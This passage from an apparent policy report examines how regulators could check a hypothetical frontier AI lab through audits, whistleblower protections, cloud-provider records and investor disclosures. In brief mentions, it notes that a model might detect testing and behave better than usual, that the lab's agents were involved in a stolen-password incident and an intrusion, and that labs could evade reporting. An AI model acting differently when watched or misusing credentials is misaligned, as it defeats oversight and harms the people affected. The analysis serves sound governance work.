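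The FRONTIER Act leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations, which could require some of this. It also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. But the fees it authorizes cover only the cost of registering developers, so Congress would have to add a way to fund a central pool.

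### Who checks the auditors

Financial auditing is the usual model for outside checks on what labs report. An outside accounting firm tests a sample of a company's records, asks banks to confirm its balances and signs an opinion on whether the accounts follow published standards. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB, a private nonprofit under the SEC, registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work, and can fine or ban them. It inspects the biggest firms every year and most others at least once every three years, and charges listed companies and brokers to fund its work.

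The PCAOB's inspections regularly find poor work. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors choose many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But accountants have had more than a century to develop their methods, and their overseer still finds faults this often. A new profession of AI auditors would need at least as much inspection.

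Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The law relies on other safeguards, such as having independent directors choose the auditor and rotating the partner in charge of the audit every five years. The example lab's accounts get none of this protection, because the PCAOB does not inspect audits of ordinary private companies.

Auditing a frontier lab's safety claims also differs from auditing a company's accounts. An accountant can confirm a cash balance with the bank, but no outsider can confirm that a model will not deceive its developer. Accounts mostly describe a year that has ended, while a safety opinion concerns what a changing model might do next. A large accounting firm also has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, whereas an auditor of frontier labs would have few.

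Investors can also sue accountants who miss a fraud. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, leaving only claims for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Some protection may be justified, since one disaster could bankrupt any firm that had signed off on the model. But the Act's shield would remove an important reason for verifiers to be careful, so licensing would have to supply another.

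To get a license, a verifier would submit its methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

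Brundage and colleagues would instead create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit like the PCAOB that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing of verifiers directly to the Under Secretary, whose office does not yet exist. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill authorises no money or special hiring powers for the office, though the office must write the licensing rules within 180 days. The post argues that working more closely with the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be faster. Delay matters because very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the office first licensed one with room for a client, and the duty would never begin if the office licensed no one.

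### Who reads the result

Under the FRONTIER Act, the yearly auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A licensed verifier must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot press for changes before the government sees it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors, which is fair. A lab could comment on the draft in writing, and the regulator could receive both the draft and the comments.

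The bill is unclear about whether officials would see the whole yearly audit. One provision gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report on request, while the general rule on redactions requires the developer to send an unredacted copy. A drafter should give officials the full report, since the most useful findings at a lab like this one will probably be too sensitive to publish.

Two other provisions may not work for a developer that has no product or is moving quickly. The developer must keep the yearly audit report for as long as one of its models is deployed, plus five years. The example lab never deploys anything, so it could argue that the period never starts. The bill also sets a date for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the report. Both problems could be fixed by requiring developers to keep the report for five years after its completion and by setting a deadline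 of, say, 90 days for finishing it.

For verifiers, the bill has much tighter deadlines:

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act yearly audit | FRONTIER Act verifier | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | did the developer comply? | did it follow its framework? | are its safeguards adequate? | are its claims true, and do its practices meet relevant standards? |
| Frequency | yearly from 2028 | yearly | at least every six months | periodic reviews, checks after major changes and automated monitoring |
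| Who chooses | the developer | the developer | the developer, from licensed bodies | the company, with limits on shopping for an auditor |
| Urgent findings | no special rule known for auditors | none for auditors | to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if catastrophe is imminent | findings lapse when key assumptions no longer hold |

After a verifier's report, a developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do about each recommendation, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the response is enough. The example lab's agents could do a lot of work in those three weeks, but few regulators act faster. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would also displace the Illinois audits if it passed.

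### Immature standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Crowell & Moring quote the law, and the FRONTIER Act uses similar words. Accountants know what this means because their profession has written its standards down. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent yet, so an auditor could choose an easy method and call it accepted.

Developers are cautious about how much outsiders can contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims but cannot replace a company's internal safety work. That is true, but it is no argument against checking that the internal work took place.

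Aviation software developers must document their work throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. Kierans and colleagues offer this as an encouraging precedent and argue that the rules helped innovation by making liability more predictable. But an auditor of a trained network has to rely on indirect evidence. An engineer can trace a requirement for an autopilot to particular lines of code and their tests, but a trained network has no line of code for "do not deceive the operator".

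Outside checks should begin with facts that already have good tests. Accountants can now check spending, and security firms can test defenses. Until auditors agree on methods for judging a model's behavior, they can give the regulator confidential opinions that don't trigger automatic penalties. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and a rule that demanded firm conclusions too early would make that more likely. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or could sell audits, so they may gain from a larger market, but this warning goes against that interest.

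### An audit of the example lab

A practical audit would take place in two visits. The first would fill the four weeks of May, after training ends and before the agents start work on June 1. The second would begin in early September, once the lab has updated its safety case after the stolen-password incident. The staffing below is a rough estimate:

| Work | When | People | Weeks | Person-weeks |
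|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun evaluations and design new ones | May | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Test the security of the weights | May | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Reconcile computing and spending | September | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Sample the agents' logs and human reviews | September | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Compare decisions with the framework, interview staff | September | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Lead both visits and write the reports | both | 2 | 10 | 20 |
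| **Total** | | **15** | | **68** |

The lab would have at most nine auditors on site at once, which is still a lot for a company of 60. At $15,000 per person-week, their work would cost about $1 million. Running the tests on 1,000 chips for four weeks would add $1.3 million. Together, these costs are a little over 0.1% of what the lab spends on computing each year.

The auditors would need to read the scheduling records, invoices, logs and board minutes in full. They could run tests on the model without taking a copy of it. Only two or three of them would need to know how the lab trained it.

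Auditing ten such labs would take 680 person-weeks a year, or about 15 people working full time. The shortage is therefore mainly of people who know frontier models and have no stake in a lab. Many of the best candidates have worked at a lab and still own its shares. The FRONTIER Act bars a financial interest between the developer and the auditing firm, but for individual auditors it requires only that the report disclose their conflicts. A stricter rule would make them sell their shares first, which is difficult when the shares have no public market. Auditors could at least decline to audit any lab they own shares in, or its direct rivals.

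Even a good audit would miss things. If the lab bought computing through another company, the invoices might never appear in its accounts. The model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The agents get their new permission on October 15, about two weeks after the second visit, so an opinion that relied on human approval would then be out of date. This is why Brundage and colleagues would have findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. The lab should have to tell the auditors about such a change on the day it happens.

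The auditors would also struggle to find out about a researcher's spoken warning to a manager, or a worrying result that nobody wrote down. Employees know about these but need a safe way to report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for not giving whistleblowers one.

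## Protecting employees who report concerns

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organization, usually their own employer. The example lab has no customers, so a whistleblower there will almost always be one of its 60 employees. Whether any of them speaks up depends partly on what the lab can legally do to them afterwards.

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has passed protections for one industry or type of offense at a time, often after a scandal. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Employee Protection Statutes* has separate entries for consumer products, consumer finance and antitrust, among many others. An AI researcher who wants protection has to find a law that covers their situation.

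### Reporting fraud

Suppose a researcher learns that the example lab lied to its 25 funds by telling them its model had no outside connection. That lie may be securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the best-known law protecting people who report such fraud, probably wouldn't help the researcher. It protects employees who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, but mainly at companies that have registered securities with the SEC or have to file regular reports with it.

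In 2010, Congress extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections to employees of listed companies' subsidiaries. Before then, the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. A researcher at a private lab would therefore gain protection if a listed company bought the lab, and perhaps if the lab did contract work for one. The researcher would also gain protection under a reform that made the lab register its shares, such as the Senate's $700 million valuation test.

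The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies directly. It lets the SEC reward people whose original information leads to a successful case. If the penalties exceed $1 million, the reward is between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The Act also bans retaliation, and an employee who wins in court can get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

To qualify for that protection, the researcher must contact the SEC first. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said the company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not cover him because he had not told the SEC. Neither federal Act applies if the researcher tells only a manager and is then fired, but Dodd-Frank would apply if the researcher had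 already written to the SEC. The ruling gives employees a reason to go to the government before giving the lab a chance to fix the problem.

A criminal law against retaliation also covers private companies, but it protects only reports to law enforcement. Gitau and colleagues note that punishing someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense can bring up to 10 years in prison.

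### Agreements that keep employees quiet

A company can also discourage reports in advance through the contracts its employees sign. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

In September 2023 the SEC applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska. Monolith's separation agreements let departing employees file complaints with government agencies but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC treated this waiver as a violation because it removed an incentive to come forward, although the SEC knew of nobody the agreements had silenced. Monolith neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid $225,000, about what the example lab spends on computing every hour.

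The Monolith case shows that the rule covers companies with no listed shares, and that the SEC can act on the wording of a contract alone. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. If the example lab's contracts allowed such communication but forbade employees to tell a health agency what information a model can give about biological weapons, the rule would not help.

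The best-known agreements in the AI industry were OpenAI's. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the coverage, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had also broken Rule 21F-17.

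OpenAI had millions of users and much press attention when this happened. A lab the public has barely heard of would face less pressure to back down.

### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar employees from criticizing them over risks, and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked the companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other routes had failed.

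A researcher might correctly think the example lab was reckless to decide on October 15 to let its agents start training runs without human approval, but no current law forbids that decision. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the intrusion into Hugging Face and warned a government body about it.

Some laws already avoid this gap. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. New York applies a similar standard to private employers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the state's law covers contractors and can apply to a danger to just one person. British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, so an employee of Ineffable Intelligence in London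 may have better protection than an employee of a similar lab in California.

### What SB 53 protects

California went part of the way in 2025. SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer, so they cover the example lab despite its lack of revenue. They protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee can report either of two things:

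- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of SB 53

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but doesn't have to be right. According to FindLaw, which reproduces the provision, the employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, but the press is not listed. LawAI adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

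Nobody yet knows how many employees this covers. The Act's whistleblower chapter (enacted text hosted by the law firm Sidley) counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage, a broader definition than the Act's own reporting rule uses. LawAI therefore thinks anyone who works on information security might qualify. On a narrow reading, only the safety team would. At the example lab, the narrow reading might cover four people and the broad one 20, and an employee would not know which was correct until a court decided the case.

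Contractors are not covered. An earlier version of the bill protected them, but the legislature removed that protection in September 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This leaves out many of the people who test AI models for dangerous behavior, because labs often hire them on contract.

California's general whistleblower law protects all other employees when they report a violation of any law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. An OpenAI employee, for instance, could report that the company had ignored its own frontier AI framework. The example lab has so few duties under SB 53 that its employees have little to report beyond a hidden incident or a false statement. A law that gave the lab more duties would therefore also give its employees more protection.

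The remedies are fairly strong. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees. Since SB 53's civil penalties don't apply to the example lab, and the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, an employee's lawsuit may be the most serious legal threat the Act creates for the lab.

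The lab must also tell its covered employees about these rights, with a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing every year. But only a large developer has to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the developer doesn't have to share it with that director.

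The table shows how these laws would apply if the example lab and its staff were all in California.

| What the employee reports | To whom | Does the law forbid retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab lied to its funds | the SEC, in writing | yes, under Dodd-Frank and California law |
| The lab lied to its funds | a manager only | yes, but only under California law |
| The lab hid an incident it had to report | a state agency | yes, for any employee |
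| The model could help someone kill thousands of people | the Attorney General | yes, if the employee's job covers such risks; otherwise probably not |
| The agents could do $50 million of damage to another company | the Attorney General | probably not; the damage is far below $1 billion and the lab may have broken no law |
| Any of these dangers | a newspaper | no clear protection |

The fifth row may be the most common case. A warning about a model that might kill 30 people would not meet SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage people from coming forward, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of accident precisely enough to know whether it qualifies.

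A report may lead to no action even if the employee who made it is protected. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, and that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and governor an annual anonymized summary of employees' reports, which should at least show whether anyone is making them.

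### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five cosponsors from both parties introduced it in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses, which matter at a lab whose most valuable asset is its model weights.

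Employees could report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. In the version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and the company could not use a contract signed beforehand to force the dispute into private arbitration.

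Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify several weaknesses:

- The bill protects a report about danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond". If the example lab added one alarm after the stolen-password incident, it could argue that it had responded and that the employee had no protection.
- It covers violations of federal law but not state law, although most of the enacted American rules on frontier AI come from the states.
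- Someone who tests a lab's model on behalf of an outside organization may be neither the lab's employee nor its contractor. The auditors who visit the example lab could therefore fall outside the bill.
- It voids a confidentiality agreement after an employee has made a protected report, but doesn't punish the company for using the agreement to scare people beforehand. The authors would copy Rule 21F-17.

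The proposal would also fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation. The example lab has no revenue, so a drafter would need to base the fine on something else.

Congress has been slow to act. The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee, and 22 groups urged the chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. As of late August, the amendment had not been adopted.

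The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also contained whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act offers employees less. It would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially. But the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review only the reports that developers submit, and could ignore those from the public. If the bill also displaced the state duties it targets, employees could no longer rely on protection for reporting breaches of those duties.

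### The European Union's rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and, as LawAI notes, family members. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The example lab would have to comply if its 60 employees were in Europe, while SSI, with about 50, would be borderline.

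An employee can also report directly to the authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for reports about breaches of the AI Act. It accepts anonymous reports and lets officials exchange messages with the sender, which helps because a first report is often too vague to act on. The directive's protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026.

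The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance if the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. But the disclosure must generally concern a breach of EU law, which includes conduct that defeats the law's purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to internal use, so an engineer in a Berlin office could not be sure that the lab's conduct was a breach. The engineer would need only reasonable grounds to believe it was, which reduces the risk created by this uncertainty.

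### A lab of 60 people

Anonymity is hard to keep in a small company. Suppose six people at the example lab can see the logs of the August 20 incident, and two of them objected in a meeting. If an official calls the following week with questions about a stolen password, the lab will suspect those two. At a company with 5,000 employees, several hundred people might have seen the same logs. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who used an internal channel, especially if only a few people can use it. It adds that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

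A regulator can hide the source of a report better than the lab can. If the regulator already inspects every lab at random times and asks for a sample of logs, it can include the August 20 logs in its next request without revealing that anyone complained. The Attorney General's hotline has to keep a caller's identity confidential during its first review, but that protection ends too early for a lab this small, because the risk of exposure increases once the investigation starts.

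Employees can also lose far more than their salary. Take a researcher who earns $1 million a year and has a grant of 0.05% of the example lab, worth $16 million at its latest valuation. The shares vest (become the employee's property) evenly over four years. The lab fires the researcher after two years, and the case takes another year:

1. The researcher loses $1 million in salary and $8 million in unvested shares, or $9 million in total.
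2. If back pay means salary only, doubling it gives $2 million, or about 22% of the loss.
3. If back pay includes the $4 million of shares that would have vested during the year, doubling it gives $10 million, which covers the whole loss.

Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to mention equity explicitly because courts have not settled whether it counts as wages. One recent decision held that stock options do not. Vested shares can also be a problem because employees can't sell them on an exchange. A private lab often decides when employees may sell and who can take part, so it can punish a former employee by leaving them out of the next sale.

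Many AI researchers in the United States hold work visas tied to their employer. Those on the common H-1B visa usually have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these employees stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending.

Very few outsiders can judge whether a technical warning is right. A lawyer in the Attorney General's office may not recognize a flawed test for deception, and the best experts often work for competing labs. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets people inside AI companies anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. A regulator needs similar experts of its own, or it will tend to believe the lab.

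### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

The standard study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They traced who had brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

Among employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

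Rewards seemed to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Health care fraud often involves false bills to the government, and the False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not available. The comparison is not an experiment, and health care may differ in other ways, for instance because billing fraud leaves good records. The study also includes only discovered frauds, and the same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

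All of those companies were large and nearly all of their offenses were financial, so the figures are only a rough guide to a small lab with a dangerous model. Theranos is a closer comparison because it was private and secretive. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, contacted laboratory regulators about its blood tests as they were leaving or after they had left. Cheung's letter in September 2015 helped prompt a federal inspection that found serious problems. But the inspectors already had the power to enter the laboratory and detailed standards to check it against. An employee of the example lab could write an equally good letter today, but no agency has comparable powers over frontier models.

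Copying the SEC's rewards would not work well for AI safety. If a lab paid SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a 30% share would be $300,000, less than four months' pay for the researcher above. The example lab can't even owe that penalty. A legislature could instead pay rewards from a fund that all covered labs contribute to, and base them on how important the information was. Replacing lost salary and shares would probably matter more, since a researcher with $8 million at stake is unlikely to risk it for a small reward.

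### Employers' concerns

Neil Chilson argues in *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, that the bill's whistleblower protections could become a "layoff shield". An employee who expected to lose their job could file a report, ask a court for a quick order and delay the dismissal for months with little evidence. Chilson suggests requiring initial evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal, and allowing emergency orders only for pay or reinstatement.

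Under SB 53, a temporary order can't stop a lab from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. But one prolonged dispute would still seriously disrupt a company with four safety researchers. A reasonable compromise would be to let the court preserve the employee's pay, visa sponsorship and share vesting without making the lab restore access to its model.

Chilson also objects that regular reports to directors create a paper trail for lawyers who want to sue the company. They do, but that paper trail might also make directors pay attention. Some evidence suggests that internal reports help companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that American companies whose employees used internal hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements, though those companies may have just been better managed.

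Leaks are a bigger concern for a lab that owns almost nothing but its ideas. A worried employee could give a journalist the details of a training method, or copy the model's weights as evidence and have them stolen. Most of the laws above limit this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers, but not to the public. Federal trade secret law also protects an employee who confidentially gives a secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. It would not protect a researcher who revealed a secret to warn officials about a dangerous but legal experiment.

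False and trivial reports also take up regulators' time. In its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Frontier labs have far fewer employees than the companies the SEC oversees, so an AI regulator would get fewer reports, but it would need more time to check each one. If the law requires employees to reasonably believe what they report, it protects those who make honest mistakes but not those who invent a danger to keep a job.

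### Choices for a drafter

A rule meant for the example lab has to settle at least the following points:

- **Which employers.** Whistleblower protection costs a lab almost nothing until it retaliates, so it can apply to every frontier developer and to anyone building a frontier model, with no revenue condition.
- **Which people.** The rule should cover all current and former employees, contractors, and outside testers or auditors with access to the lab's systems. A cook who overhears an alarming conversation may have little to report, but a definition based on job duties makes everyone else guess.
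- **Which concerns.** "Substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security" is better than a number of deaths, because courts have interpreted similar words for decades. The text should add that the danger need not break any law.
- **Which recipients.** Employees should be able to choose between a manager, a regulator with technical staff and a member of Congress, with the same protection for each. Protection for going public could follow the European conditions and exclude model weights, security details and classified information.
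- **What evidence they may take.** An employee could describe where the relevant logs are and let officials collect them, so that nobody needs to carry sensitive files out of the building.
- **Which contracts are illegal.** The ban should cover an agreement that discourages protected reports even if the lab never enforces it, including one that makes an employee choose between silence and vested shares.
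- **What an employee can recover.** The rule should name unvested shares and the right to take part in share sales. It could also presume retaliation if the lab punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does for some complaints.
- **What the regulator must do.** It should acknowledge a report within a week, have an expert assess it and tell the employee what happened. It should also need no proof of a violation before it asks the lab questions.

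## Getting information from suppliers and investors

Employees take a personal risk when they report on the example lab, but its suppliers and investors also know a good deal about it and could report some of this at little risk to themselves. The lab has to rent or buy its computers from someone, and the 25 funds that invested $10 billion in it presumably saw some evidence of progress first. A regulator could use this information to check the lab's own reports, or to find a lab it didn't know about.

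### What a cloud company can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that companies renting out computing power act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. Banks already do something similar when they verify customers' identities and keep records to help stop money laundering. The paper sorts the information a cloud company might use by how easily it can get it:

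- **Billing records** show which chips a customer rented and for how long. Every provider has them, and a customer can hardly falsify them.
- **Power use and network traffic** help providers maintain their equipment, so they already collect this data. A customer could disguise its activity, but its work would probably run more slowly.
- **The load on each chip and its memory** is information that only some providers collect.
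- **Code, training data and settings** are normally out of the provider's sight.

Without seeing any code or data, a provider can probably tell large-scale training from the everyday running of a finished model, and estimate how many operations the work took. If the example lab rented its cluster, the provider could reason like this:

1. The lab has rented 100,000 chips with a combined top speed of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed it would pass 10^26 operations on the 12th day, so from then on the provider knows that the lab could have trained a frontier model.
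2. For 90 days, the chips are busy day and night and constantly exchange data. This suggests one big training run, because hundreds of small experiments would keep separate groups of machines busy at different times.
3. The chips work at about 40% of their top speed. Over 90 days, that comes to about 3.1×10^26 operations, close to the figure the lab should have reported.

The second step has become harder since 2024. Heim and colleagues were confident about detecting when a lab is pretraining a model or running a finished one, but labs now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Much of this training consists of running the model, so a provider could mistake it for ordinary use.

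A provider also cannot verify what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing might eventually make such checks possible. The chips would run the customer's work in a sealed environment and prove certain facts about it without revealing the rest.

### The customer-identification rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders. In January 2021 President Trump ordered rules for verifying foreign account holders, and in October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended them to foreign resellers of American cloud services and added reporting on AI training.

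Each cloud company would have needed a written program for checking customers' identities, certified every year, and the Commerce Department could have inspected its compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company that knew a foreign customer was training a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks would have had to report the customer's identity and details of the training run, according to JD Supra. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

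Under the rule, the US government would have learned more about foreign labs than about American ones. If Ineffable Intelligence, the British lab, had trained a large enough model on an American cloud, the provider might have had to report it. An American company like the example lab could have rented the same chips without anyone reporting it.

Steptoe pointed out that the proposal created no immediate duties. Comments were due by April 29, 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the reports on AI training lost their legal basis, but the identity checks rested on a separate order from 2021.

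Heim and colleagues recommended keeping records on American customers too, if they use enough computing power to train a frontier model. That extension is the part that would matter for the example lab.

### Senate bill S. 5616

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later, but it shows how a bill can cover chip sellers, cloud companies and data center owners and still leave out the lab that uses the computers.

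Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to collect a customer's name, the location where it would use the product, and information on who ultimately owned it. They would also have had to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. But these duties would again have applied only to business with foreign persons.

The rule for data centers had no such limit. Anyone who owned a site capable of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report its location and the owner's name. The example lab's cluster has exactly that capacity, so the report would have named the lab if it owned the site, but only the landlord if it rented. The lab could also have kept its name out of the government's records by splitting the chips between two sites, because the definition counted only machines in the same place.

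The bill defined a frontier model partly by whether it was "accessible to users in the United States". The example lab could have argued that a model without outside users did not qualify, though its own staff arguably count as users. The bill would have worked for this lab with three small changes: covering domestic customers, naming large tenants and removing the condition about users.

### What money can obtain

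Investors can ask for information that a cloud company never sees. When NVIDIA announced its partnership with SSI in July 2026, it said it had invested "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". No regulator has announced comparable access. According to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026), the deal came together within weeks, so SSI was able to arrange that access quickly.

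Nvidia and SSI plan to work together on Nvidia's present and future computing systems, using what SSI calls its insights into the future of AI. Nvidia's engineers may also learn from this work what kind of computing SSI's methods need, information that would be valuable to a competitor of SSI.

*Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. SSI was therefore willing to show its research to a company with a stake in two of its main rivals, presumably under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator would have no stake in a rival, but it also would not offer money and computers in return.

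Private investors commonly negotiate for regular financial statements, the right to inspect a company's books and sometimes a seat on its board. Their interest in safety is narrower than the public's. They want to know whether an accident would destroy their investment, and they have little reason to tell anyone else if they find that it might.

A law could require a lab to give the regulator whatever technical information it gives a prospective investor. Under a related SEC rule from 2000, Regulation FD, a listed company that tells selected investors something material generally has to tell the public too. Private labs would instead disclose the information to the regulator in confidence. The duty should cover live demonstrations, because otherwise a lab could avoid it by showing investors its model in person and writing nothing down. A regulator's expert could ask to see the same demonstration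 within 30 days. The law should also override any confidentiality agreement that stops an investor from answering the regulator's questions.

### What a listed investor must disclose

Nvidia's published accounts contain very little information about any one private lab. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*, notes that about half of the $99 billion was in private companies, many of which buy Nvidia's chips. In its report for the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) gives a single figure, $47.9 billion, for the value of its shares in private companies. It had also promised to invest another $25 billion in "AI model makers, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies".

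Nvidia announced the SSI deal the day after that quarter ended and filed the report a month later. The notes to the accounts don't name SSI, so a reader can't tell whether the $25 billion includes the deal.

This is probably legal because the main test is whether a fact would matter to Nvidia's own shareholders. The test has no fixed percentage threshold, though accountants often start from 5% and then consider the circumstances. The reported $5 billion is about 1.6% of Nvidia's $320 billion in total assets, and Nvidia made more than $5 billion in profit every eight days during the quarter.

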